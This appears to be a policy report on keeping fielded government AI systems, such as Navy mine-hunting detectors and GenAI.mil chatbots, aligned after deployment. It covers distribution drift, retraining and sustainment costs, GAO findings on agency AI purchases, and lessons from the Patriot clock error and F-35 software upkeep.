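# Keeping Government AI Systems Aligned After They Are Fielded

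## What does it mean for an AI system to stay aligned after it is fielded?

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems and use them for years. The US Navy hunts for sea mines with underwater drones that carry image-recognition software, and the US Department of Defense gives its staff commercial chatbots for planning documents and travel forms. Such systems go through tests before they enter service, but the seabed, the forms, the software and the law can all change afterwards. A system that did its job well in testing may later do it badly, or do a job that nobody wants any more.

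A fielded system is one in operational use, rather than a prototype or a pilot. In this report, it stays aligned as long as it keeps doing what its operators, the law and current policy intend. AI safety researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a model's own tendencies match its developers' wishes. Government needs the broader sense because a model can behave as its developers hoped and still assess benefits under a rule that the legislature repealed last month. The definition takes law and policy as given, so a system that faithfully carries out a bad policy counts as aligned. Where operators, policy and law conflict, the usual order of precedence applies, with statute above policy and policy above an operator's preference.

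Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) distinguish checking that a system still works as intended from checking that it follows current regulations and directives. Their paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found less discussion of monitoring for compliance than of most other kinds of monitoring.

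### Models, weights and training

An AI model is software that uses statistics or machine learning to turn an input into an output. For example, the input might be a sonar image and the output the label "mine" with a confidence score. The model produces the output through a long calculation using many stored numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does.

Programmers write a training program to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The program runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The aim is for the model to give good answers on inputs that were not among the examples. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, contrasts conventional systems, whose decision logic people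 code, with AI-enabled systems, which derive their logic from patterns in the training data.

Retraining means changing the weights of an existing model by training it on newer or additional data. Fine-tuning means training an existing general model further for a narrower purpose. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that some people use "fine-tuning" to mean updating every weight, others to mean updating a few layers of the model, and others to mean training a small add-on.

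A finished model is a file of weights plus the code that runs it. An agency can copy that file onto its own equipment, or it can connect over a network to a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's or cloud provider's servers.

### Two systems in service

The mine-hunting drone runs an object detector, a model built for one task, which is to tell explosives from fish traps and other clutter in underwater images. According to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*, sailors used to go through the footage and now review the images that the drones send. A drone receives new versions of the model by remote link when it surfaces. The Navy runs this work as Project AMMO. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*, reported a contract worth up to $99.7 million with Domino Data Lab for the software that trains, monitors and updates the detectors.

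The other kind of system is a general language model reached over a network, such as those on GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense's internal chatbot platform. A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request, so the same model can summarize a regulation, draft a plan or write code. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on August 31, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The ChatGPT on the platform is a custom version that OpenAI had announced in February (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*).

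The Navy's mine detector and the chatbots pose different maintenance problems. An expert can usually establish whether an object the detector examined was a mine, and the Navy can decide when a drone gets a new model. A request for a logistics memo has no single right answer, and a vendor builds and maintains the model that writes it. The Department of Defense test manual applies to detectors like the Navy's because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct answer. It leaves out generative AI, including the chatbots, until test procedures for it mature.

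### From purchase to retirement

For large US defense programs, DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, sets out five phases.

| Phase | What opens it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Materiel solution analysis | Decision to look for a solution | Develop requirements, compare alternatives |
| Technology maturation and risk reduction | Milestone A | Build prototypes, produce a preliminary design |
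| Engineering and manufacturing development | Milestone B | Complete the design, build and test the system |
| Production and deployment | Milestone C | Produce in small numbers, test in operational conditions, then produce in full |
| Operations and support | Fielding of the first system | Sustain the system, then dispose of it |

Sustainment is all the work and money that keep a system fit for use. It begins when the first system is fielded, so a program can have some units in sustainment while it is still building others. For software, the support phase may start as early as Milestone C. Sustainment accounts for most of a typical weapon's lifetime cost and lasts until disposal.

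Many AI models go through a shorter process before they are fielded. The Navy started its mine-hunting project with the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that brings commercial technology into the military, and an agency that subscribes to a chatbot has nothing to manufacture. Sustainment still starts at the same point. Rao and colleagues define the period after deployment as beginning when a system enters "at least partial working operation", which fits a chatbot with its first thousand users as well as a drone. Retirement is different, because an agency's use of a hosted model ends when the agency stops paying for it or the vendor stops offering it.

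### How alignment is lost

A system can fall out of alignment because its inputs change, because the model changes, or because the intention changes while the model stays the same.

Changed inputs are the most familiar case. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, described how detectors designed for uniform seabeds with little marine life did worse in coastal waters full of animals and debris. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, asked how others measure performance after deployment and listed shifts in clinical practice, patient demographics and data inputs among the causes of declining performance. An opponent may also alter a military system's inputs on purpose.

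A model changes when someone installs a new version. An operator may ask for this, as the Navy does when it sends an update to a drone, or a vendor may do it on its own schedule. The Pentagon's announcement of its ChatGPT version, which Vincent quotes, promised "additional features sequenced over time", so users should expect the product to change. One participant in workshops that Rao and colleagues held described the difficulty of keeping up with rapid vendor releases and checking that new features comply with policy before they go live. A model's behavior can change without new weights, too. Afdideh and colleagues catalogue 48 techniques for modifying an existing model, some of which alter only the instructions or reference documents that accompany each request. Compressing a model to fit smaller hardware can also matter, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider the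 effects.

The remaining case, which gets less attention and is peculiar to government, is a change in law or policy that the model doesn't reflect. A legislature passes a statute, an agency rewrites an eligibility rule, or a commander issues a rule of engagement that takes one class of vessel off the target list, and the model keeps producing the outputs that were right the week before. US policy on AI itself changed in 2025. On April 3, as the Department of Energy (2026) recounts, the White House budget office (OMB) replaced the previous administration's memos on buying AI. On December 11 it added two principles for language models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applied them to existing contracts, which agencies should amend "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before taking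 up an option to extend. Between a new policy and the next contract option, an agency may therefore be running a model that it bought to a different standard.

The causes often occur together. Domino's chief operating officer gave Stone the example of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that then had to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The water and seabed are different, which is a change of inputs, and the Navy also wants the detector to find different objects, which is a change of intention. The executive said that the company's software could make the drones ready in a week rather than a year. This is an illustration from the company selling the software, but gCaptain also reports a Navy-side account of updates that once took six months and now take less than a week.

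Weapons policy already addresses all of these causes. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons, a variant of an approved weapon is no longer covered by the earlier approval if it differs enough in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures. The clause appears in *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a defense toolkit on responsible AI. Algorithms belong to the model, environments and countermeasures to the inputs, and missions and target sets to the intention, so monitoring only the software would miss four of the five.

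### Why a model can fail when its code has not changed

In an ordinary benefits program, a programmer writes a line that rejects any household with a monthly income above $2,000. If the programmer types $200 by mistake, the program has a bug from the day the line is written. The bug produces the same wrong result whenever the same case comes up, and an engineer who finds the line can correct it and work out what else depends on it.

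A model's code carries out multiplications and additions, and much the same code could run a detector for mines or one for tumors. The two detectors would differ in their weights, which condense whatever regularities the training examples contained. Some of those regularities are accidents of where and when people collected the data. In *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems*, Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023) describe a model that detects vehicles from the ground and fails when the background changes from town to countryside, even though the vehicles are the same and the code runs correctly. They observe that changing the background of a picture does not affect a traditional digital system.

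The failing detector will still pass its original acceptance test on the original images, because its performance on those images hasn't changed. The fault lies in how the model fits its present surroundings, so an engineer can find it only with data from those surroundings. Retraining the model to fix it, as Cruickshank and Kohtz describe the process, ideally changes only the weights and leaves the code alone. But new weights can alter the model's behavior on any input, including inputs it used to handle well.

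Testing in advance cannot close the gap completely. An engineer can test many kinds of machines at two temperatures and reasonably assume they will work at the temperatures in between. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, warns that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small differences in input, and that no underlying theory lets testers predict how a system will behave between test points. It concludes that testing has to continue after fielding.

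A hand-written program, like an AI model, goes wrong if nobody updates it after the legislature raises the income limit. But an analyst can find the old figure in the program and replace it, whereas no single weight in a model holds the figure.

### Two forms of drift

Distribution drift is a growing difference between the data a model meets in use and the data its developers built and tested it on. Statisticians describe it with two quantities. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the right answer. $P(x)$ is how often each kind of input turns up, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. Together they make up the whole pattern of the data:

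$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Either factor can move while the other stays put.

In covariate shift, also called virtual drift, the mix of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the example of snow, which changes how a picture of a car looks but not the fact that it shows a car. As an invented example, suppose a benefits office has a model that reads 98 percent of scanned pay slips correctly and 70 percent of slips photographed with a phone. While 90 percent of slips are scans, it gets about 95 percent right overall. Then the office closes its counters, 60 percent of slips arrive as phone photographs, and overall accuracy falls to about 81 percent, even though the model is as accurate on each kind of slip as before.

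When $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the same input calls for a different answer. This is called concept drift, or real drift, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* notes that it can degrade a model even if the inputs look the same as before. In another invented example, every crab pot of a certain make in a detector's training images was harmless, but an enemy then begins to pack explosives into pots of that make. The sonar image is identical, so the detector still labels these pots "harmless" even though they are now dangerous.

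A change in the law can have the same mathematical form. If the income limit rises from $2,000 to $2,400, the right answer for a household with $2,200 changes from "not eligible" to "eligible" although its application is the same. But an agency can prepare for a new statute because it has a text and a starting date, while the change in the crab pots comes without notice.

*Drift Happens* (2026) adds label shift, a change in how common each right answer is. It matters for rare targets. For example, a detector might catch 90 percent of mines and raise a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless objects. If 100 of 1,000 objects are mines, it raises 135 alarms, and two in three are real. If only 10 are mines, it raises about 58 alarms, and fewer than one in six is real, even though the detector is just as accurate on each kind of object.

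According to Afdideh and colleagues, software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, whereas repairing concept drift typically requires new examples with correct answers, which someone has to supply. Official documents do not always distinguish between these forms of drift. The FDA request uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, and lists changes to clinical guidelines separately as another influence on how a system behaves. Afdideh and colleagues use two more terms for large general models. Prompt drift occurs when people start asking for different things, and alignment drift occurs when safety or cultural standards change but the model does not.

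## Who maintains, retrains and re-evaluates a model once it is bought?

When a model drifts, people have to notice the drift, collect new examples, supply the right answers, retrain the model and check the result, then repeat the work when conditions next change. *Planning for AI Sustainment* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2024) describes this work for a military system and estimates its cost. Cruickshank and Kohtz were both US Army majors at the Army Cyber Institute, a research center at West Point.

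### The recurring tasks

Staff monitor the model for as long as it is in use, watching the incoming data for changes and the outputs for mistakes. They also save new examples from the field and label each one with the right answer, for instance by marking every tank in an image. They may retrain the model on a schedule or when the terrain or the enemy's behavior changes. After retraining, they load the new weights onto each vehicle, drone or server.

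Under the majors' plan, specialists renew and certify the model about once a year. They replace it with a more up-to-date design, revise the list of objects it can recognize and test it inside the system. They also teach users how to monitor and retrain it, and certify that it is safe and meets the department's ethical rules.

An agency can pay contractors to do all of this, use its own people, or divide the work.

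| Task | Contractor only | In-house | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data and outputs | Contractor | Service members or civil servants | Service members or civil servants |
| Collecting and labeling data | Contractor | Service members or civil servants | The same, with contractors helping at busy times |
| Retraining and reinstalling | Contractor | Service members or civil servants | Service members or civil servants, following the contractor's procedure |
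| Designing tests and retraining procedures | Contractor | Government data scientists | Contractor |
| Renewal and certification work | Contractor | Government data scientists | Contractor |

Cruickshank and Kohtz recommend the mixed arrangement. In their 2023 paper, they compared it to the way the Army maintains other equipment, where a unit does the frequent jobs itself and a depot does the occasional big ones. A government official still has to authorize the system to operate, whoever does the work.

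A hosted model, such as the chatbots on GenAI.mil, is an extreme case of leaving upkeep to the contractor. The vendor keeps the weights, retrains the model and often charges by use. The agency can monitor the answers and run its own tests. If it finds a problem, its main options are to ask the vendor for a fix, change the instructions sent with each request, or find another model.

### What the work might cost

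For each task, Cruickshank and Kohtz multiply an hourly rate by the hours of work, and then add up the results over all the tasks and all the models in the system:

$$C = \sum_{m}\sum_{i} r_{m,i}\left(\sum_{t} h_{m,i,t}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the cost over some period, $r_{m,i}$ is the hourly rate for task $i$ on model $m$, and $h_{m,i,t}$ is the number of hours the task takes at event $t$, such as a training exercise. A system with two similar models costs twice as much to maintain as a system with one.

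The example is a notional target-recognition system for a tank or drone, with a single object detector that works on one kind of imagery. Each year an armored brigade takes the system to a major training center and to one or two exercises of its own. The detector needs retraining before the training-center visit because the scenery there differs from that at home. A captain and a staff sergeant run the work from the brigade's command post. They receive data from the vehicles at least once a day, over the network or on drives that arrive with the supplies. Under the contractor-only plan, two company representatives replace the captain and staff sergeant.

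The table below multiplies the paper's average hours for one event by its contractor rates in dollars per hour.

| Task | At home | At the training center |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 32 × 60 = 1,920 | 40 × 80 = 3,200 |
| Collecting and labeling data | 120 × 40 = 4,800 | 320 × 75 = 24,000 |
| Monitoring the data | 80 × 60 = 4,800 | 160 × 80 = 12,800 |
| Monitoring the model | 80 × 60 = 4,800 | 160 × 80 = 12,800 |
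| Renewal and certification, once a year | 180 × 120 = 21,600 | none |

If each task is done once, a training-center visit costs $52,800 and a home exercise costs $16,320. The yearly renewal brings a brigade's annual cost to about $91,000 with one home exercise and $107,000 with two. The paper's 20-year totals average more per year, partly because they include inflation.

The paper estimates that contractor-only upkeep for nine brigades would cost about $30.2 million over 20 years. The mixed plan would save nearly $11.6 million of that, or 38 percent. In the slides for their talk, Cruickshank and Kohtz put the saving for a single brigade at slightly over $1 million. They also suggest that contractor-only model upkeep could make up a third of the total cost of sustaining the sensor.

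The hours are illustrative, and the paper warns that the 180 hours for renewal "could vary wildly" because nobody has yet done all of its parts together for such a system. Contractors do the renewal under both plans, so if it took 360 hours, both totals would rise by about the same amount and the saving in dollars would hardly change.

The saving is more sensitive to the hourly rates. For soldiers, the paper uses median salaries plus $4 or $5 an hour for training, which leaves out housing, health care and pensions. For contractors, it uses median industry rates for data scientists and labeling services, but a defense contractor might well add overhead and profit. The real gap between soldier and contractor rates could therefore be wider or narrower than the paper's.

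The formula also covers only labor, which may not be the largest cost. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a proposal to license targeting AI for the XM-30, the Army's planned infantry combat vehicle. The Army rejected the proposal, which was priced at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. One year of those fees would have cost over 16 times as much as 20 years of contractor labor in the brigade example. The systems are different, but an agency that focuses on who should label images and neglects the license terms may miss the larger savings.

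### Who holds the duty

In the Department of Defense, responsibility for a purchased model starts with the program office, which buys a system and manages it through its life. On a large weapon program, a product support manager in that office plans the upkeep. The military services' software centers can also do part of the work. For example, the Army's Software Engineering Center analyzed an option for an existing Army sensor that split software upkeep evenly between contractors and government staff. Cruickshank and Kohtz used figures from that analysis for comparison.

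Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how clearly the Defense Department's software acquisition rules cover what a program office should do about a model. They took two imaginary programs through the rules' planning steps, an AI targeting program and a flight-planning program without machine learning. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

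Guidance on testing the targeting program was rated explicit because of supplementary documents from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Guidance on maintaining it after fielding was rated partial. A program must have a plan for product support, and the White House budget office's 2025 memo on buying AI supports contract terms for monitoring and updates. But the rules don't define how much drift should lead to retraining. They also don't make clear who must produce and maintain the labels, without which retraining may become impossible. The same rules were adequate for the flight planner.

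Lugo and Davis expect many program offices to fall back on local expertise or on whatever approach the contractor defines, because a government team must already know about drift to ask for anything better. Their evidence comes from documents rather than real programs, and one person did all the rating, but it does identify a gap that a program office would have to fill by itself.

The department filled part of this gap in September 2026 with an instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), issued under its newer name, the Department of War. The instruction requires every component, including the military departments and defense agencies, to set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, check them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. It doesn't mention retraining, and it lets each component decide which of its offices will do the monitoring.

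Responsibility for testing is also divided. The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems assigns duties to six senior officials, including the chief AI officer, and to the heads of components. The chief AI office therefore has a part in re-evaluation, but the manual does not make it responsible for maintaining all of the department's models.

The Army has tried to build a shared AI service for its programs, called Project Linchpin. European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025) describes it as an effort to "deliver trusted AI" across the Army, led by the office that buys the Army's intelligence and electronic warfare equipment. Partners include the Army's AI Integration Center and the Pentagon's chief AI office. According to GAO, Linchpin's contracts cover common AI infrastructure and test services, which individual programs would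 otherwise have to arrange themselves.

Linchpin's future is uncertain. In October 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the Army planned to bring the project under its next-generation command network. Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, who ran the parent office, expected a new name but added, "I don't see the Army walking away from that capability". By December the parent office had been renamed Capability Program Executive for Intelligence, Electronic Warfare, and Sensors (Breaking Defense, 2025). GAO still called the project Linchpin in April 2026.

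A separate GAO review of the network found that the Army had identified costs of about $3.3 billion through fiscal 2026 but had limited information about long-term costs. A program office that expects to retrain its models through the network therefore has little basis for a 20-year cost estimate.

Civil agencies have chief AI officers who work mostly on policy and oversight, while upkeep tends to fall to the office that bought the system and to its vendor. Under the budget office's memo, as GAO summarizes it, agencies are to bring together people with technical, legal, privacy and purchasing expertise, and to be able to evaluate a system regularly throughout its life. An agency's independent evaluations should use test data that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot see.

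### Which budget pays

US defense budgets separate the money for developing a system from the money for operating and maintaining it, but retraining doesn't always fit neatly into either category. If the Navy retrains a mine detector for a murkier seabed, it restores performance the detector used to have, which looks like maintenance. Teaching the detector to find a new kind of mine adds a capability, which looks like development, and one training run could do both.

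Linchpin officials told GAO that the traditional sequence of developing a system for five years and then moving it to operations and maintenance does not suit AI. They also said that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure that supports it afterwards. Programs used to buying hardware find it hard to predict what cloud services and computing power will cost. GAO warns that an agency may therefore acquire a system it cannot afford to keep.

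Who does the work also affects which account pays for it. Cruickshank and Kohtz treat contractor support as an operation and maintenance cost, while soldiers' salaries come from the military pay account. If a program office gives the labeling to soldiers, its own costs may therefore fall by more than the government's total costs.

Two changes could make retraining easier. The September 2026 instruction makes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment responsible for aligning budgets and contracts with continuous software delivery. The fiscal 2026 defense budget request included three pots of flexible funding for the Army, which Breaking Defense (2025) described as a way to shift money when priorities change. Retraining would benefit from that flexibility, since a unit may not know a year ahead where it will operate or what it will need to detect.

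### Who is there to do it

Officials from all five agencies GAO interviewed said limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made it hard to buy AI. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which uses machine learning to spot unusual network activity, rely on such experts to oversee the vendor after the award, but had trouble getting them and reported delays. The Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor for its benefits-claims system.

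GAO did this work between October 2024 and April 2026, while the federal government was shedding many civilian employees. The interviews are good evidence of the shortage, but GAO didn't measure how much of it came from those departures, or whether the people who left had been maintaining models. The effect of the staffing cuts on model upkeep is still unknown.

Uniformed staff may not easily fill the gap. In the brigade example, a training-center visit takes 680 hours of work. Split equally between two people, that is 340 hours each, or about four weeks of 12-hour days. The paper describes two people as a minimum and allows contractors to help with labeling, so the plan isn't impossible, but it would leave a captain and a staff sergeant little time for other duties. Myers (2026) also reported in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many Army units are not built for data work.

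The Army is experimenting with central support. Its Data Operations Center began as a six-month pilot in April 2026, and in November the Army extended it by 12 months while leaders decided on its future (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). For now, a program with a 20-year upkeep plan cannot count on the center lasting that long.

### What happened in 13 purchases

GAO's review of 13 AI acquisitions shows how four agencies handle these duties in practice. It covered four acquisitions each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. It chose the cases for variety, so they can't show how common any problem is.

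Most of the contracts and agreements bought AI as a service, so the vendor did much of the upkeep. How well that worked depended on the terms of the contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool for drafting disaster-preparedness plans through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and then found that it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. In Project Maven, which uses computer vision to find possible military targets in imagery, early contracts lacked the detailed requirements that officials needed to hold vendors to weekly deliverables. Maven's managers are now adding performance measures to follow-on contracts, and they have studied costs over time to build an estimate that includes sustainment.

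GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases. For example, FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing storm and flood damage from aerial images was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor how to improve the model but did not record their advice, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another 12 months. Staff using the same contract elsewhere in the country might have had to discover the weakness themselves. By February 2026, FEMA had retired both this model and the planning tool.

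Veterans Affairs had a similar experience with a model for detecting signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses. It dropped the model in January 2023 because the improvement did not justify the cost. It did not record any lessons, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

Officials told GAO that their departments' policies did not require them to record lessons learned. GAO recommended that all four agencies change these policies, and all agreed. GAO's web page on the review lists every recommendation as open. Unrecorded lessons are a particular problem for model upkeep, because the next person to work on a model needs to know where it fails in order to choose new training data and tests.

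### Contractors or government staff?

Having the contractor maintain a model is the simplest arrangement to plan, and it gives an agency access to data scientists it would struggle to hire. The vendor can also deliver improvements quickly if it is already updating a commercial product. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample thought the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms did.

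The main argument against outsourcing this work is that a model may need frequent attention. Cruickshank and Kohtz point out that a unit moving between countryside and towns might need to retrain its detector several times during one operation. If a contractor has to make every change, the costs and delays add up. Pay-per-use services can become very expensive under heavy use, and they need a network connection that a unit in the field may not have. A vendor also has a conflict of interest when it measures the performance of its own model, so the agency has reason to keep its own test data even if it hands over everything else.

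In-house upkeep keeps the work close to the people who see the model fail. Many of the frequent tasks require training but not an advanced degree, since a technician with a good guide can retrain a model using a procedure someone else designed. Choosing the procedure and designing the tests are much harder, and agencies say they lack those skills. A service that trains soldiers for this work also has to keep them in it. If they soon moved to other posts, the allowance of $4 or $5 an hour for training would be too low.

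The mixed plan has the stronger case for a detector whose weights the government can change, mainly because it gives the frequent tasks to the people on site. But the support for it is only a scenario with estimated costs, and a year's trial in a real brigade would give better information about the hours required than refining the formula would.

An agency that uses a hosted model has fewer responsibilities to divide, and its most important one is evaluation. GSA evaluates models for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' chatbots. GSA officials run a set of performance tests on leading models over time, partly to decide whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

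### Can AI agents do the work?

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps on its own, such as writing code, running it and correcting the errors. Agents could plausibly take over some monitoring, labeling and retraining. The September 2026 instruction encourages defense components to automate software development with AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and that developers remain accountable for the result.

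The Army also plans to use advanced models in Project Gatekeeper, a service that speeds up security accreditation for vendors' software. The service opened in October 2026, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the models would come later. These uses of AI involve writing and checking software, and they don't establish that any agency has agents maintaining a fielded model.

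If agents took on labeling and monitoring, most of the saving that the brigade estimate attributes to using soldiers instead of contractors would disappear, because those tasks fill 640 of the 680 hours at the training center. But Cruickshank and Kohtz suggest that newer generative models could let users fine-tune a model almost while they are operating it, which would strengthen the case for having people in the unit who know how to do it.

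## What does the record of older government software lead one to expect?

Most of the AI models that governments use are only a few years old, so nobody has seen how 20 years of upkeep affects one. Governments have run conventional software for much longer, and auditors, testers and judges have examined some of it in detail.

### A clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was protecting the air base there, but it did not engage the Scud because the system was searching the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the computer kept time.

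After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be when the radar next looked. The computer then processed only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If an object appeared inside the gate, the system treated it as a Scud, and the battery could fire at it.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimals, and the computer had room for only 24 binary digits. Cutting off the rest made each tick too short by about 0.000000095 seconds, according to *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. There are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the error by then was:

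$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate away from the Scud.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud after running for about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. The distances in the table assume a missile flying at about 2,000 meters per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last distance would be about 575 meters, which is still far too large an error for the Patriot to track the missile.

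The rounding error alone doesn't explain the failure, as Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, pointed out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so an error that affects both times equally should almost vanish when the computer subtracts one from the other. Write $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the true times of the pulses and $\varepsilon$ for the relative error, which was about one part in a million. If the software converts both times in the same inaccurate way, the result is

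$$t_2(1-\varepsilon) - t_1(1-\varepsilon) = (t_2 - t_1)(1-\varepsilon)$$

For pulses one second apart, that is wrong by about a millionth of a second. But programmers had modified the 20-year-old code several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one modification added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one:

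$$t_2 - t_1(1-\varepsilon) = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1$$

The extra term, $\varepsilon t_1$, grows for as long as the system stays on, so an incomplete improvement made a harmless flaw dangerous.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack, on February 11, when the project office in Alabama received data from recorders that Israeli units had attached to their Patriots. The data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. US commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might cause an unexpected shutdown. The office released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and they didn't use the Israeli data to work out the limit. The new software reached Dhahran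 on February 26, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have cleared the error by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

The Scud might still have got through, since Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, but the battery never had the chance to fire at it. Its designers had expected it to operate in Europe, staying in one place for a few hours at a time and shooting at aircraft less than half as fast as a Scud. The Army used it for a different job and ran an endurance test only after the war.

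### The F-35's threat libraries

Of all the older systems, the F-35 fighter's mission data files come closest to an AI model that needs retraining. Each of the US military's more than 800 F-35s carries a mission data load, a set of files that specifies what its sensors should search for and how to recognize what they detect, such as a friendly or hostile radar. These files need continual rewriting because they can become outdated when an enemy changes a radar's signal, even if the aircraft's code stays the same.

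A laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida writes and tests a separate load for each region where US F-35s might fight. It needs equipment that can imitate many enemy radars at once. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found in its fiscal 2020 assessment that the laboratory had eight high-quality signal channels on each of its two test lines, up from three. But the F-35 program office's own 2014 study had recommended 16 to 20. The program office had also cut funding for testing new loads in flight.

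Lack of money was only part of the problem. The department had set aside $45 million for laboratory upgrades in fiscal 2014 and 2015, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2017, but the program office never started the contracts. When the laboratory bought new signal generators, it could not use them until it completed a year-long process to get authorization to operate. The laboratory also has to support several generations of F-35 hardware at once, because older aircraft stay in service after new ones arrive.

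In 2017, DOT&E expected a fully verified load for a new version of the F-35's software to take 12 to 15 months. In 2021 the Air Force set up a wing partly to speed up these updates, which its commander said had historically come "maybe annually or semi-annually" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*). By April 2025 a mission data file typically took three months, and a Navy team had just finished one early for a Marine squadron aboard the carrier Abraham Lincoln (Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025)). These figures suggest that a routine update still takes months, but they cover different jobs, so they don't prove that the work became four or five times faster.

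The laboratory's troubles also show that the brigade estimate of AI upkeep is incomplete, because it covered hours of labor but no test equipment. A unit that retrains its own detector will need some way to test the new version against targets it may never have encountered.

### The F-35's logistics software

Squadrons manage maintenance, spare parts and flight operations through the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), a network of servers and laptops linked to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. In June 2017, Marine Corps units in Yuma, Arizona, stopped flying because a new version of ALIS was not properly tracking the wear on engine parts.

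GAO reports that the department has been working since January 2020 on a replacement for ALIS, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The program office first planned to move all of the ALIS software to new hardware in a single update. By 2024 it had decided to move the software in pieces, with a release every six months. Each release would take 18 months to develop, so developers would be working on several at once (DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024). Meanwhile, squadrons were receiving ODIN servers that still ran ALIS software (DOT&E 2024). DOT&E's assessment for fiscal 2025 still refers to ODIN as the system replacing ALIS.

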